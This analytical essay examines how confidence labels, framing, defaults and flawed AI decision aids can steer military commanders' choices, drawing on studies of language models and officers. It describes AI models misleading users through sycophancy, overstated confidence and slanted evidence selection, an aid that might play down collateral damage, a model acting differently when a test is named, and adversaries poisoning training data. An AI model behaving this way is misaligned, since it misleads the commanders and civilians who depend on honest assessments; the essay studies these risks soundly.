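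In intelligence reports, "confidence" describes the basis for a judgement, such as the quality of the sources, while "likelihood" describes how probable the event is. ODNI forbids analysts to state both in the same sentence. An officer trained on such reports could take "high confidence" on a decision aid to mean good sources, when the label indicates only a score above 75 percent.

The rule has not ended the confusion. In a 2019 paper, the US National Intelligence University complained that agencies used different criteria for confidence levels and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". It also noted that confidence and probability are hard to separate, since it makes little sense to call an invasion almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgement. ODNI's standards remain in force, and the director reapproved them in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

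A language model that summarises reports adds another translation. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but their average for "possible" was about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people. The paper also cites research in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement attached to it. If an aid turns an analyst's words into a score, that score could therefore reflect the model's view as well as the analyst's.

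### The estimates before the bin Laden raid

Numbers do not guarantee clarity either. In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) collects the published accounts of the advice he received. The leader of the CIA team put the chance that bin Laden was there as high as 95 percent, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60. Most people put it at about 80 percent, and some put it as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion".

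Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that for an immediate decision, a range is logically no different from a single figure. They compare it to drawing a marble from one of two identical-looking urns, one with 40 percent red marbles and the other with 80 percent. Someone who can't tell the urns apart has a 60 percent chance of drawing red. Likewise, a president given equally credible estimates of 40 and 80 percent should act as if the chance were 60 percent.

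Averaging probability estimates works best when advisers interpret the same evidence differently. If two analysts start from even odds and each reaches 80 percent from independent evidence, the combined odds are 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. A decision aid that averages their estimates would show 80 percent.

Obama's figure was lower than most of his advisers' estimates. After the raid he called it "a 55-45 situation" in a television interview (WUSF, 2014), and other accounts say he treated it as even odds. The estimates of 95, 80, 60 and 40 percent average about 69. He may have given the sceptics more weight, or he may have shaded his estimate towards caution, which Friedman and Zeckhauser describe as a general tendency when the odds are unclear. *The Point Of Probabilities* interprets his remark as meaning that he had to decide without knowing whether bin Laden was there, not as a statement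 of odds. Bin Laden was in the compound, but one outcome can't show whether the analyst at 95 percent was better calibrated than the one at 60.

The spread did contain useful information about whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser want advisers to give one estimate of likelihood and separately assess how far new intelligence might move it. A commander could then weigh the value of another day's surveillance against the risk that the target leaves.

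### Language models' stated confidence

A language model's output can include a confidence level, in words or as a number. Researchers can compare this level with the model's token probabilities, which are the probabilities it assigns to possible next pieces of text, including possible answers to a question.

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, especially on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models stated 88 percent confidence on average and were right 79 percent of the time. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. They put the chance that their guess was within one year at 34 percent, when it was actually 10 percent, and the chance that it was within 20 years at 81 percent, when it was actually 92 percent. If military aids behave similarly, their scores will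 be most inflated for the hardest identifications.

Models built for step-by-step reasoning were much better calibrated on the same test. They averaged 53.5 percent confidence and 54.2 percent accuracy, while the other models averaged 66.5 percent confidence and 52.8 percent accuracy. All 11 models are now old, so the result is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how large the error is in current systems.

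Newer models are not always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions. Guessing at random and stating 25 percent confidence would give a Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better, and five models did worse. The worst, at 0.37, was one of Google's more recent releases at the time. The two best scored 0.10, about the same as the one human volunteer.

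The form of the question can matter too. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14 percent of uncertain cases when it used words, but in 80 percent when it gave a number. An aid might therefore look more or less certain depending on which format its designer chose.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests why a model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is right. Models answered questions and stated their confidence, then later decided whether to give each answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Their stated confidence predicted this decision considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated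 confidence did.

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match this internal information greatly reduced the calibration error. A commander may therefore see a less well-calibrated figure than the software could provide.

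### How people respond to a machine's confidence

People are poor at judging a model's reliability from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked participants to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling the two apart. A decision aid could likewise gain a commander's trust just by giving longer explanations.

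Opening a model's explanation with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure" strongly affected people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where this wording matched the model's token probabilities, people's confidence was better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most participants knew too little to improve on the model's answers, so they could do little with a warning that it might be wrong. An officer with a second source of intelligence could make more use of such a warning.

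Other evidence on how much labels matter is mixed:

- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the AI was actually right made a smaller difference.
- In an experiment with 5,151 Americans, Warren and colleagues found that confidence and source indicators had a small effect on first impressions of a chatbot. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right, but a commander approving a strike has to decide before learning that.
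- *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.
- *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which a system's observed accuracy affected acceptance of its advice more than its stated confidence did.

These results suggest that labels affect people's feelings about an answer more reliably than their actions. The last result is only limited reassurance for targeting, because users there may seldom find out whether the machine was right.

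### Precise numbers and false precision

The dispute between Kent and the "poets" over whether to express probabilities as numbers continues. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a number makes a person's belief clear without implying that the belief is exact. Someone who would rather bet on a coup than on drawing a red marble from an urn with 30 red marbles out of 100 already thinks the chance of a coup is at least 30 percent, even if they don't say so. Numbers also let a commander apply a cut-off. If a strike requires a probability of at least 75 percent, the word "likely" doesn't establish whether that requirement is met, because its official range is 55 to 80 percent.

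Critics reply that the evidence rarely supports such fine distinctions. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief doubts that any person or AI can forecast human behaviour to within five percentage points, and says that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the directive's framework. This objection applies less to the directive, whose middle ranges are 10 to 25 points wide, than to a screen that shows "73 percent". Such a figure may also pull a commander's own estimate towards it, as other machine-generated numbers do. The Defense Intelligence Agency tried percentages in two of its main product lines in 1976, according to the CIA, but later dropped the experiment.

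For a decision aid, the strength of the objection depends on what the number describes. If software has classified thousands of vehicles whose identity people later confirmed, "73 percent" can be a tested frequency, at least while the enemy's vehicles and camouflage stay much the same. No such record exists for a river crossing that no army has attempted under these conditions, so the last digit means very little there, even though the two figures can look identical on the commander's screen.

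## Whether laboratory effects hold for trained officers and staffs

Most of the experiments on framing, defaults, decoys and anchors tested students, shoppers or online workers, who decided alone and with little at stake. Commanders have years of training, a staff and responsibility for lives, which should make their choices harder to steer. But they may also be rushed and tired, and may have relied on the same decision aid for months, which could make steering easier.

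Experiments on how soldiers use AI mostly test whether people accept a machine's answer, not whether the options listed, or their wording, influence what people choose.

### Cadets identifying aircraft

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, each cadet judged ten aircraft under a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds the cadet then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

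In the easier rounds, participants could check the algorithm's advice against a guide. Cadets switched from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9 percent), compared with 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent) for the public. These totals include rounds in which the algorithm was right and this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and attitudes to and experience of AI.

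Cadets were also more influenced than the public by how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not. This description made almost no difference to the public. Cadets' responses did not differ significantly between human and algorithmic advisers.

This is fairly good evidence that the cadets were harder to mislead on this task, but weak evidence that their training was the reason. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores helps, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were more familiar. Horowitz said the cadets' training is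 "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

The experiment differed greatly from command. Its participants were cadets, and each round had one right answer and no competing plans. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because the machine didn't point it out. Those errors most resemble a commander's failure to notice a missing plan. In the earlier framing experiment at West Point, cadets took more risks when the wording stressed losses, so resisting wrong advice does not seem to protect against framing.

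### Rejecting good advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting a wrong classification.

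Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the easier rounds and the public in 45.1 percent, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more open to good advice. These figures probably exaggerate aversion. The totals match the number of all easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, and anyone who got correct advice and did not switch appears to count as rejecting it, even if they already had the right answer. If the cadets were as accurate as they were in practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 200 of the 229 cases counted as rejections.

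A larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), offers better evidence. It reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting aid, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the aid. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

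Approving fewer strikes when the information comes from an AI aid rather than from officers is a mistake only if the aid is at least as reliable as the officers. Comparing the two approval rates also does not show whether people approved the right number of strikes. For example, if the evidence justifies 40 strikes out of 100, and people approve 60 when the information comes from an aid and 70 when it comes from an officer, they show aversion to the aid but still approve 20 too many based on its information.

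Soldiers may also ignore a machine. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 short films each and asked them to decide whether to fire a remote weapon at a person who appeared. Objects in the films were labelled correctly, incorrectly or not at all, as if by an AI system, and the labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants chose correctly. The researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Participants could also see whether the person was carrying a rifle or a camera, whereas a commander comparing a river crossing with a road attack cannot see how either will turn out.

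### Accepting answers that people could have corrected

Civilians using a chatbot behaved very differently. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from handing over a limited task, such as using a calculator to do a sum. In three experiments, they gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

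In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 79.8 percent of the time. The chatbot also made them more confident (77 percent, compared with 65 percent for people working alone), although about half its answers were wrong.

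The 79.8 percent figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many people would have made the same mistakes without it. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, and the faulty chatbot gave the wrong answer that the puzzles tend to elicit. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 percent is a better measure of the harm, and it is still a large effect for a tool that people were free to ignore.

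Shaw and Nave's participants may have differed from the soldiers more because of the task than because of who they were. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and the Australians could look at the scene, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could ask for help before forming a view. A commander who asks an aid to draft plans is much like someone who asks a chatbot to solve a puzzle. If the task explains the difference, the reassuring military results may not carry over to planning.

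### Time pressure and stakes

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the time limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. But people who consulted a faulty chatbot followed its advice about as often with the time limit (72.3 percent) as without it (74.6 percent). The pathologists gave an AI's estimate slightly more weight when hurried, though this may have been sensible. There is therefore strong evidence that haste worsens people's own judgement, but only weak evidence that it makes them defer more to AI.

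Higher stakes seem to help, but only partly. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the other group, and followed its right answers slightly more often. It was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but still accepted most of the wrong ones.

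The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A commander has far more at stake than 20 cents, but may wait days to learn whether a decision was right, or never find out. Rewards also don't remove every effect of advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were less willing to say so even when the advice was wrong and they were rewarded for accuracy. A commander's equivalent of "I don't know" is waiting for more intelligence or sending the staff back for another plan.

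In the Israeli experiments, people became more reluctant to act on the aid's advice as the expected collateral damage rose, which suggests that high stakes can also make people warier of machines. This caution protects against a bad strike recommendation, but it is less useful when every plan on the list will kill people and the commander has to choose one.

### Experience and rank

Experience offers moderate protection against wrong answers. The more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But experts also develop shortcuts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which experienced software developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. An experienced planner might similarly assume that a plan is sound because it passed the staff's five tests. The experiments with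 politicians suggest that expertise has no clear benefit against framing.

There is much less evidence on rank. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which found that trust in AI varied only a little with rank. The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, left humans some control and came under international oversight. Lushenko's earlier article, *Trust but verify* (2024), reports that American service members overall questioned the merits of working in teams with machines.

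Such attitudes predict behaviour poorly. The West Point cadets were more enthusiastic about AI than the public, yet followed its errors less often. But in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its wrong answers. Rank may matter more after a decision aid makes a mistake, because a junior officer who notices the mistake still has to tell a senior one.

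### Long use and fatigue

Users learn not to check an aid that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

A better aid can let fewer errors through even if its users check it less carefully. Suppose one aid makes 10 errors in 100 recommendations and its users catch half of them, so 5 get through. A better aid makes only 1 error in 100, but its users catch only a tenth of its errors, so on average 0.9 per 100 get through. The danger comes when conditions change, for instance because the enemy adopts new camouflage. If the better aid then makes 10 errors in 100 and its users check no more carefully than before, 9 get through.

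Long-term use of AI aids may also weaken the skills needed to catch their errors. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to an AI became worse at working without it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* found little evidence that the Pentagon was taking steps to keep users of its AI tools sharp, or even monitoring how the tools affected them.

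Evidence on fatigue is more indirect. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence about an officer at the end of a night shift. Experiments that occupied people's minds with a second task produced conflicting results for anchoring, and mental load differs from fatigue. Tired officers probably check an aid's output less, but this is a guess based on how checking works rather than a measured effect on steering.

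### What a staff can correct

A commander rarely decides alone, and a second reader can catch what the first one missed. If three officers each have an independent 40 percent chance of noticing a flaw in a plan, the chance that at least one of them does is 78 percent. That chance drops to 40 percent if all three read the same AI summary and therefore notice the same things.

Suppose five officers estimate casualties, each with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 30, and a machine's forecast has pulled all five estimates up by 20. Averaging the estimates reduces the standard deviation of the random error to about 13 but does not reduce the shared error of 20. The average will look more trustworthy because the officers seem to agree.

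Shared software could make such agreement more common. According to Defense One, a paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory argues that language models can make their users think more alike and push out unusual ways of reasoning. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who helped write it, said this could discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that help them identify rare exceptions.

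Group review should therefore work best when members use different sources and form their own views before hearing each other's. The argument for this is mainly statistical, and the experiments with cadets, Israeli personnel and trainee officers all measured individual decisions. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with teams. They point out that a headquarters can also create the problem if its procedures require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Staff who followed those procedures correctly could then pass on the algorithm's errors.

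### Whether the effects add up

A decision aid's list of options can contain a default, a decoy, a frame and an anchor at once, but most experiments test one at a time. Suppose a commander is evenly split between two plans, and each of three effects alone would raise the chance of choosing the first plan to 60 percent, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. If all three apply in full, the odds become 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, and the chance rises to 77 percent. If the second and third effects add nothing to the first, the chance is 60 percent. It is also 60 percent if two effects favour the first plan and the third, equally strong, favours the second.

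Pharmer, Martey and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Firewall Breached*, tested combinations of warnings and first-account balances in a game in which 196 undergraduates broke into bank accounts. Some players read that stealing from "3 or more accounts" in a round was very risky, and others read only that stealing from "too many" was. The first account in each round held about $215,000 for some players, $5,000 for others and an ordinary amount for a third group.

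In the first round, players with the vague warning stole from accounts worth $147,265 on average if they had seen the large account first, and $109,858 if they had seen the small one first. For players whose warning contained a number, the averages were nearly equal, at $109,443 and $105,869. One anchor seemed to cancel the other, but this is only suggestive because the direct test of whether the two anchors affected each other was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). By the second round, neither anchor had a detectable effect on the value of the accounts players chose. Players saw up to ten accounts in a round and learned whether they had been caught, which is faster feedback than a commander gets on a campaign plan.

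The decoy result went the other way. Players chose which computer system to attack, and some saw an extra, more suspicious option meant to make the middle one look safer. Among players given the numerical warning, the share choosing the most secure system fell from 57 to 35 percent when the extra option was present. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that a specific warning made players read the options more carefully. However, the middle option's share also fell, from 43 to 40 percent, because a quarter of the players chose the supposed decoy.

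One game with students cannot establish a general rule for how effects combine. Its two anchors, the number of thefts and the value of an account, concerned different things and so did not clearly push players towards the same choice. In a decision aid, by contrast, the plan listed first will often also have the highest score, the recommendation and perhaps a finished order, all of which favour it.

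## How a flawed decision aid steers without intending to

Faults in a decision aid's scoring, training or data can skew a commander's choice before the commander sees anything, because they change which plans the aid puts forward. This can happen without the developer or the headquarters intending it.

### Benefits the aid does not count

An aid ranks plans by a score, which can include only what the aid has figures for. Fuel and flying time are easy to count, but surprise and the goodwill of villagers along the route are not. Suppose that, counting everything that matters to a commander, an air landing is worth 90 points, a river crossing 80 and two road attacks 75 and 70. Surprise accounts for 25 of the air landing's points, so an aid with no measure of surprise gives it 65 and ranks it last. If the aid shows only the top three plans, the commander never sees the air landing and chooses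 the river crossing.

In a 2025 US Air Force experiment on matching weapons to targets, software produced a course of action in 10 seconds, while a person took 16 minutes. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that some of the software's plans ignored necessary factors, such as by proposing infrared-guided weapons in unsuitable weather. An officer who knows the forecast can catch that mistake. If the software had instead ruled out those weapons because its weather data still showed fog that had lifted, the officer would have had no plan using them to check.

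Training can create a similar gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe how developers might accidentally reward an aid for choosing easily confirmed targets, so that it ranks minor targets above important ones. They also suggest that an aid rewarded for following doctrine could do badly against an enemy using irregular tactics. Both examples are plausible, but neither is a documented military failure.

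The list of actions that developers give a model can also affect its choices. In the crisis simulation in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), language models chose from 30 actions, 15 of which involved military force. The paper acknowledges that this mix may have made the models more aggressive. An aid that builds plans from a library of mostly attacks could be skewed toward force in the same way.

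### Several plans that are really one

Software can generate far more plans than anyone can read. In the same series of Air Force experiments, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. Each tool produced about 300 solutions per problem, so a person or a program has to discard nearly all of them.

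A decision aid that keeps only the highest-scoring plans tends to keep near-copies, because similar plans get similar scores. Suppose that crossing a river at three neighbouring fords scores 82, 81 and 80, and an air landing scores 79. If the aid keeps the top three, it drops the air landing over a one-point difference, and the commander can choose only which ford to cross.

In a thesis that also tested AI models for anchoring, Last found very little variety in the strategies the models chose. The 31 acquisition professionals and eight AI models in the study considered a missile meant to arm four types of aircraft. They had to decide whether to develop all its features in one step or spread them over two or three increments.

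| Strategy | People | AI runs |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 7 (23%) | 231 (96%) |
| Two increments | 13 (42%) | 9 (4%) |
| Three increments | 11 (35%) | 0 |

In reality, the armed services approved the one-step strategy and cancelled the programme six months later. The successor they fielded was developed in increments, the general approach that 77 percent of the people chose. All nine AI runs that chose increments came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the other seven models always chose the one-step strategy.

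Last measured variety with Shannon entropy, where *p* is the share of answers that chose each strategy:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

If everyone chooses the same strategy, H is 0. An even split between three strategies gives the maximum of 1.585. The people scored 1.54, or 97 percent of the maximum, and the AI runs scored 0.23, or 15 percent. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the effective number of strategies, about 2.9 for the people and 1.2 for the AI runs.

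The people had an advantage because they had discussed the benefits of incremental development before answering. None of them proposed the design that the successor used. One cancelled programme also can't show that AI models usually choose worse strategies than people.

The result on variety is more informative, but the models were asked for only one strategy per run, so it doesn't show whether they could have written three different plans on request. Still, it suggests that asking a model for its best plan three times is a poor way to get three different options.

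Last's scoring of the answers points to a possible cause. The seven uniform models got top marks for meeting the official requirements and the lowest marks for weighing conflicting evidence and using the risk data. They kept every required feature even though the file rated the risk of combining them as medium to high.

### Options that match what users already think

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to favor answers that fit a user's views over more accurate ones. One likely cause is training on human ratings, because people often rate agreement highly. A military aid could develop a similar bias if developers retrained it on plans that commanders had approved. If commanders approved road attacks more often than air landings, the aid would offer more road attacks, and the next set of records would contain even fewer air landings. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a more dangerous case,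 in which an aid plays down collateral damage because an accurate estimate would complicate the mission.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that sycophancy can mislead even a perfectly rational user without any false statement. In the paper's model, a person tells a chatbot a hypothesis, *h\**, and receives a new piece of evidence, *d*. An unbiased source draws the evidence from *p*(*d* | truth), while a sycophantic one draws it from *p*(*d* | *h\**), so it supplies what the person would expect to see if the hypothesis were right. The person doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as if the source were unbiased.

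Suppose two officers each think an enemy is equally likely to attack from the north or along the coast. Reports point north 80 percent of the time if the attack is coming from the north, and 20 percent of the time if it is coming along the coast. The first officer tells the aid "north", so the aid selects reports as if that were true. The officer then has an 80 percent chance of seeing a report that raises their belief in a northern attack to 80 percent, and a 20 percent chance of seeing one that lowers it to 20 percent. The average is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68 percent. The second officer says "coast" and ends up, on average, 68 percent sure of that. Both have become more confident, but neither has learned anything about the enemy. Further reports selected this way would make each officer even more confident.

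Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people in such tasks guess a narrower one, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants saw three numbers, stated a guess and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the numbers for the later rounds.

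| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a list that fitted the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instruction | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A chatbot with no special instructions had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants who saw random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the chatbot without special instructions. In a fifth group, where the chatbot was told to praise people's thinking, 11.8 percent found the rule, so flattery doesn't seem to be the main problem.

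The task was abstract and took about five minutes, with nothing at stake. People in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final confidence rating, which makes the 56.8-point fall less certain. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the chatbot could have treated each guess as a request for verification, so its replies may not have been meant to please. An officer who says "I expect them from the north" could trigger the same response.

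### The officer's own numbers and wording

In Last's study, most of the models repeated the missile programme's optimistic estimates. A number in an officer's prompt can likewise influence an aid's answer. Suppose an officer guesses that holding a bridge takes 5,000 troops and types that figure into the aid. The aid would have estimated 9,000 from the evidence alone, but the guess pulls its answer halfway, to 7,000. The officer then averages that answer with the original guess and gets 6,000. If the aid had not seen the guess, averaging would have given 7,000. The guess was counted twice, so it received three-quarters of the weight instead of half.

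The problem is worse if a staff officer writes the prompt and the commander, who sees only the answer, takes it for an independent opinion.

A question's wording can carry over into a model's answer in the same way. *FramingQA* (2026) tested models on law, medicine, finance and robotics questions that presupposed an answer. The models gave inconsistent answers about the same facts when the presupposition changed. A military equivalent would be asking "Why is the northern route safer?" before anyone has established that it is. Batista and Griffiths also cite research in which models agreed with a user's stated wrong belief 63.7 percent of the time on average.

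Sometimes a model gives a slanted answer because the user asked for one. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found that every model it tested tended to comply when a prompt openly asked it to support or challenge a position, but that the effect was much weaker when the prompt only implied the slant. A commander can reasonably ask for the best case for a plan, but if someone copies the answer onto a slide without the question, readers may mistake it for a balanced assessment.

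Some apparent biases in language models may also be imitations of famous experiments. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120B a choice between a sure option and a gamble. The model nearly always took the sure option when the prompt didn't name the framing test, whether the wording stressed gains or losses. With the test named, it took the sure option 99.4 percent of the time with the gain wording and 37.5 percent with the loss wording. An officer's prompt is unlikely to name a psychology experiment, so textbook tests may exaggerate how much framing affects an aid in use.

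### Language models that follow defaults and order

An AI agent that gathers information from forms and websites encounters the same defaults and ordered lists as a human user. If a supply form has one route already selected, the agent may recommend a plan based on that route. The commander sees the plan and the reasons for it, but not the form.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight models with people in a game about choosing baskets of prizes. Players had to pay to reveal what was in each basket. People chose a basket 88 percent of the time when it was labeled the default, and 51 percent of the time when it wasn't. Several models chose the default almost every time, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate. When the game suggested a random basket at the start, people took it 37 percent of the time, and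 the models took it between 62 and 99 percent of the time.

Following the default was a good strategy in this game because the default was the basket with the most prizes. The models that always took it earned slightly more points than people did. The results with random suggestions are better evidence of a fault. GPT-4o earned as much as people did when neither got a suggestion, about 171 points, but no more than 159 when given a random one, while people still earned 172.

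Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran more than 80,000 shopping trials with 17 models, including GPT-5. In each trial, an agent chose between two similar products. The effects below are percentage-point changes in the chance of choosing a product.

| Feature of the product | People | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewed first | 4.0 | 16.7 | −9.2 | 88.8 |
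| Higher rating | 5.0 | 61.8 | 46.7 | 2.9 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.5 | 32.5 | −0.9 |
| Nudge, such as "best seller" | 9.9 | 13.4 | 37.2 | 0.5 |

The human figures come from only 30 people. Choosing a cheaper or better-rated product can be reasonable, so the order in which products appear is a clearer test of bias, because it is unrelated to their quality. The effect of order was large in a few models and not statistically significant in most. But when the products had the same rating and price, most models favoured the one shown second. Order may therefore matter most when two plans are about equally good.

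The agents also overreacted to instructions. When the prompt mentioned a tight budget, they chose mainly on price and gave other features much less weight. A commander who tells an aid to limit casualties might similarly get plans that almost ignore speed.

Newer models are still susceptible to nudges. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in a simulated grocery shop. Without a nudge, the agents chose the target product 50 percent of the time. When it was preselected, they chose it 92 percent of the time with step-by-step reasoning switched off and 86 percent with reasoning set to high. When they were told that other customers preferred the product, they chose it 96 percent of the time with reasoning off and 98 percent with it set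 to high.

Results varied widely around these averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the default only 48 percent of the time, which is no more than chance. The agents also had little reason to resist a default when choosing groceries, and developers have since released newer models.

The wording around a default may matter more than the choice of model. In two cooperation games, *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that models followed a default more when the prompt made it read like an instruction, and less when the prompt presented it as something they were permitted to choose. A small change in wording could change whether the same model followed the default. An army that rewrites its prompts after testing a model may therefore have to test it again.

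### Inputs shaped by an enemy

An enemy can exploit an aid's faults without getting into the software. Suppose there are 10 real missile launchers under camouflage and 40 inflatable dummies in the open. The aid ranks targets by confidence, and it gives the dummies 85 percent and the real launchers 60 percent. A commander who has time to review just the top 20 targets sees only dummies. Every strike the commander approves is then wasted, even though the aid sorted the targets correctly by score.

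Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn of false sensor signals and of tampering with the data used to train a model. Their example of an aid combines satellite images and intercepted messages with civilians' social media posts about troop movements, which an enemy could fake. The shopping experiments suggest that a single line of text can sway a model, but they don't show how a military aid would weigh a false post against a satellite image.

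### Whether human staffs are any better

Human staffs have all these faults too. American units inflated body counts because the Pentagon measured them, and Kissinger described departments that put their favourite policy between two absurd ones. Swedish officers were reluctant to lower an earlier threat rating, and many people in Last's study anchored on the programme's estimates. A flaw in an aid is therefore a reason to reject it only if the staff it would replace does better. At Nellis, fewer than half of the human plans were viable.

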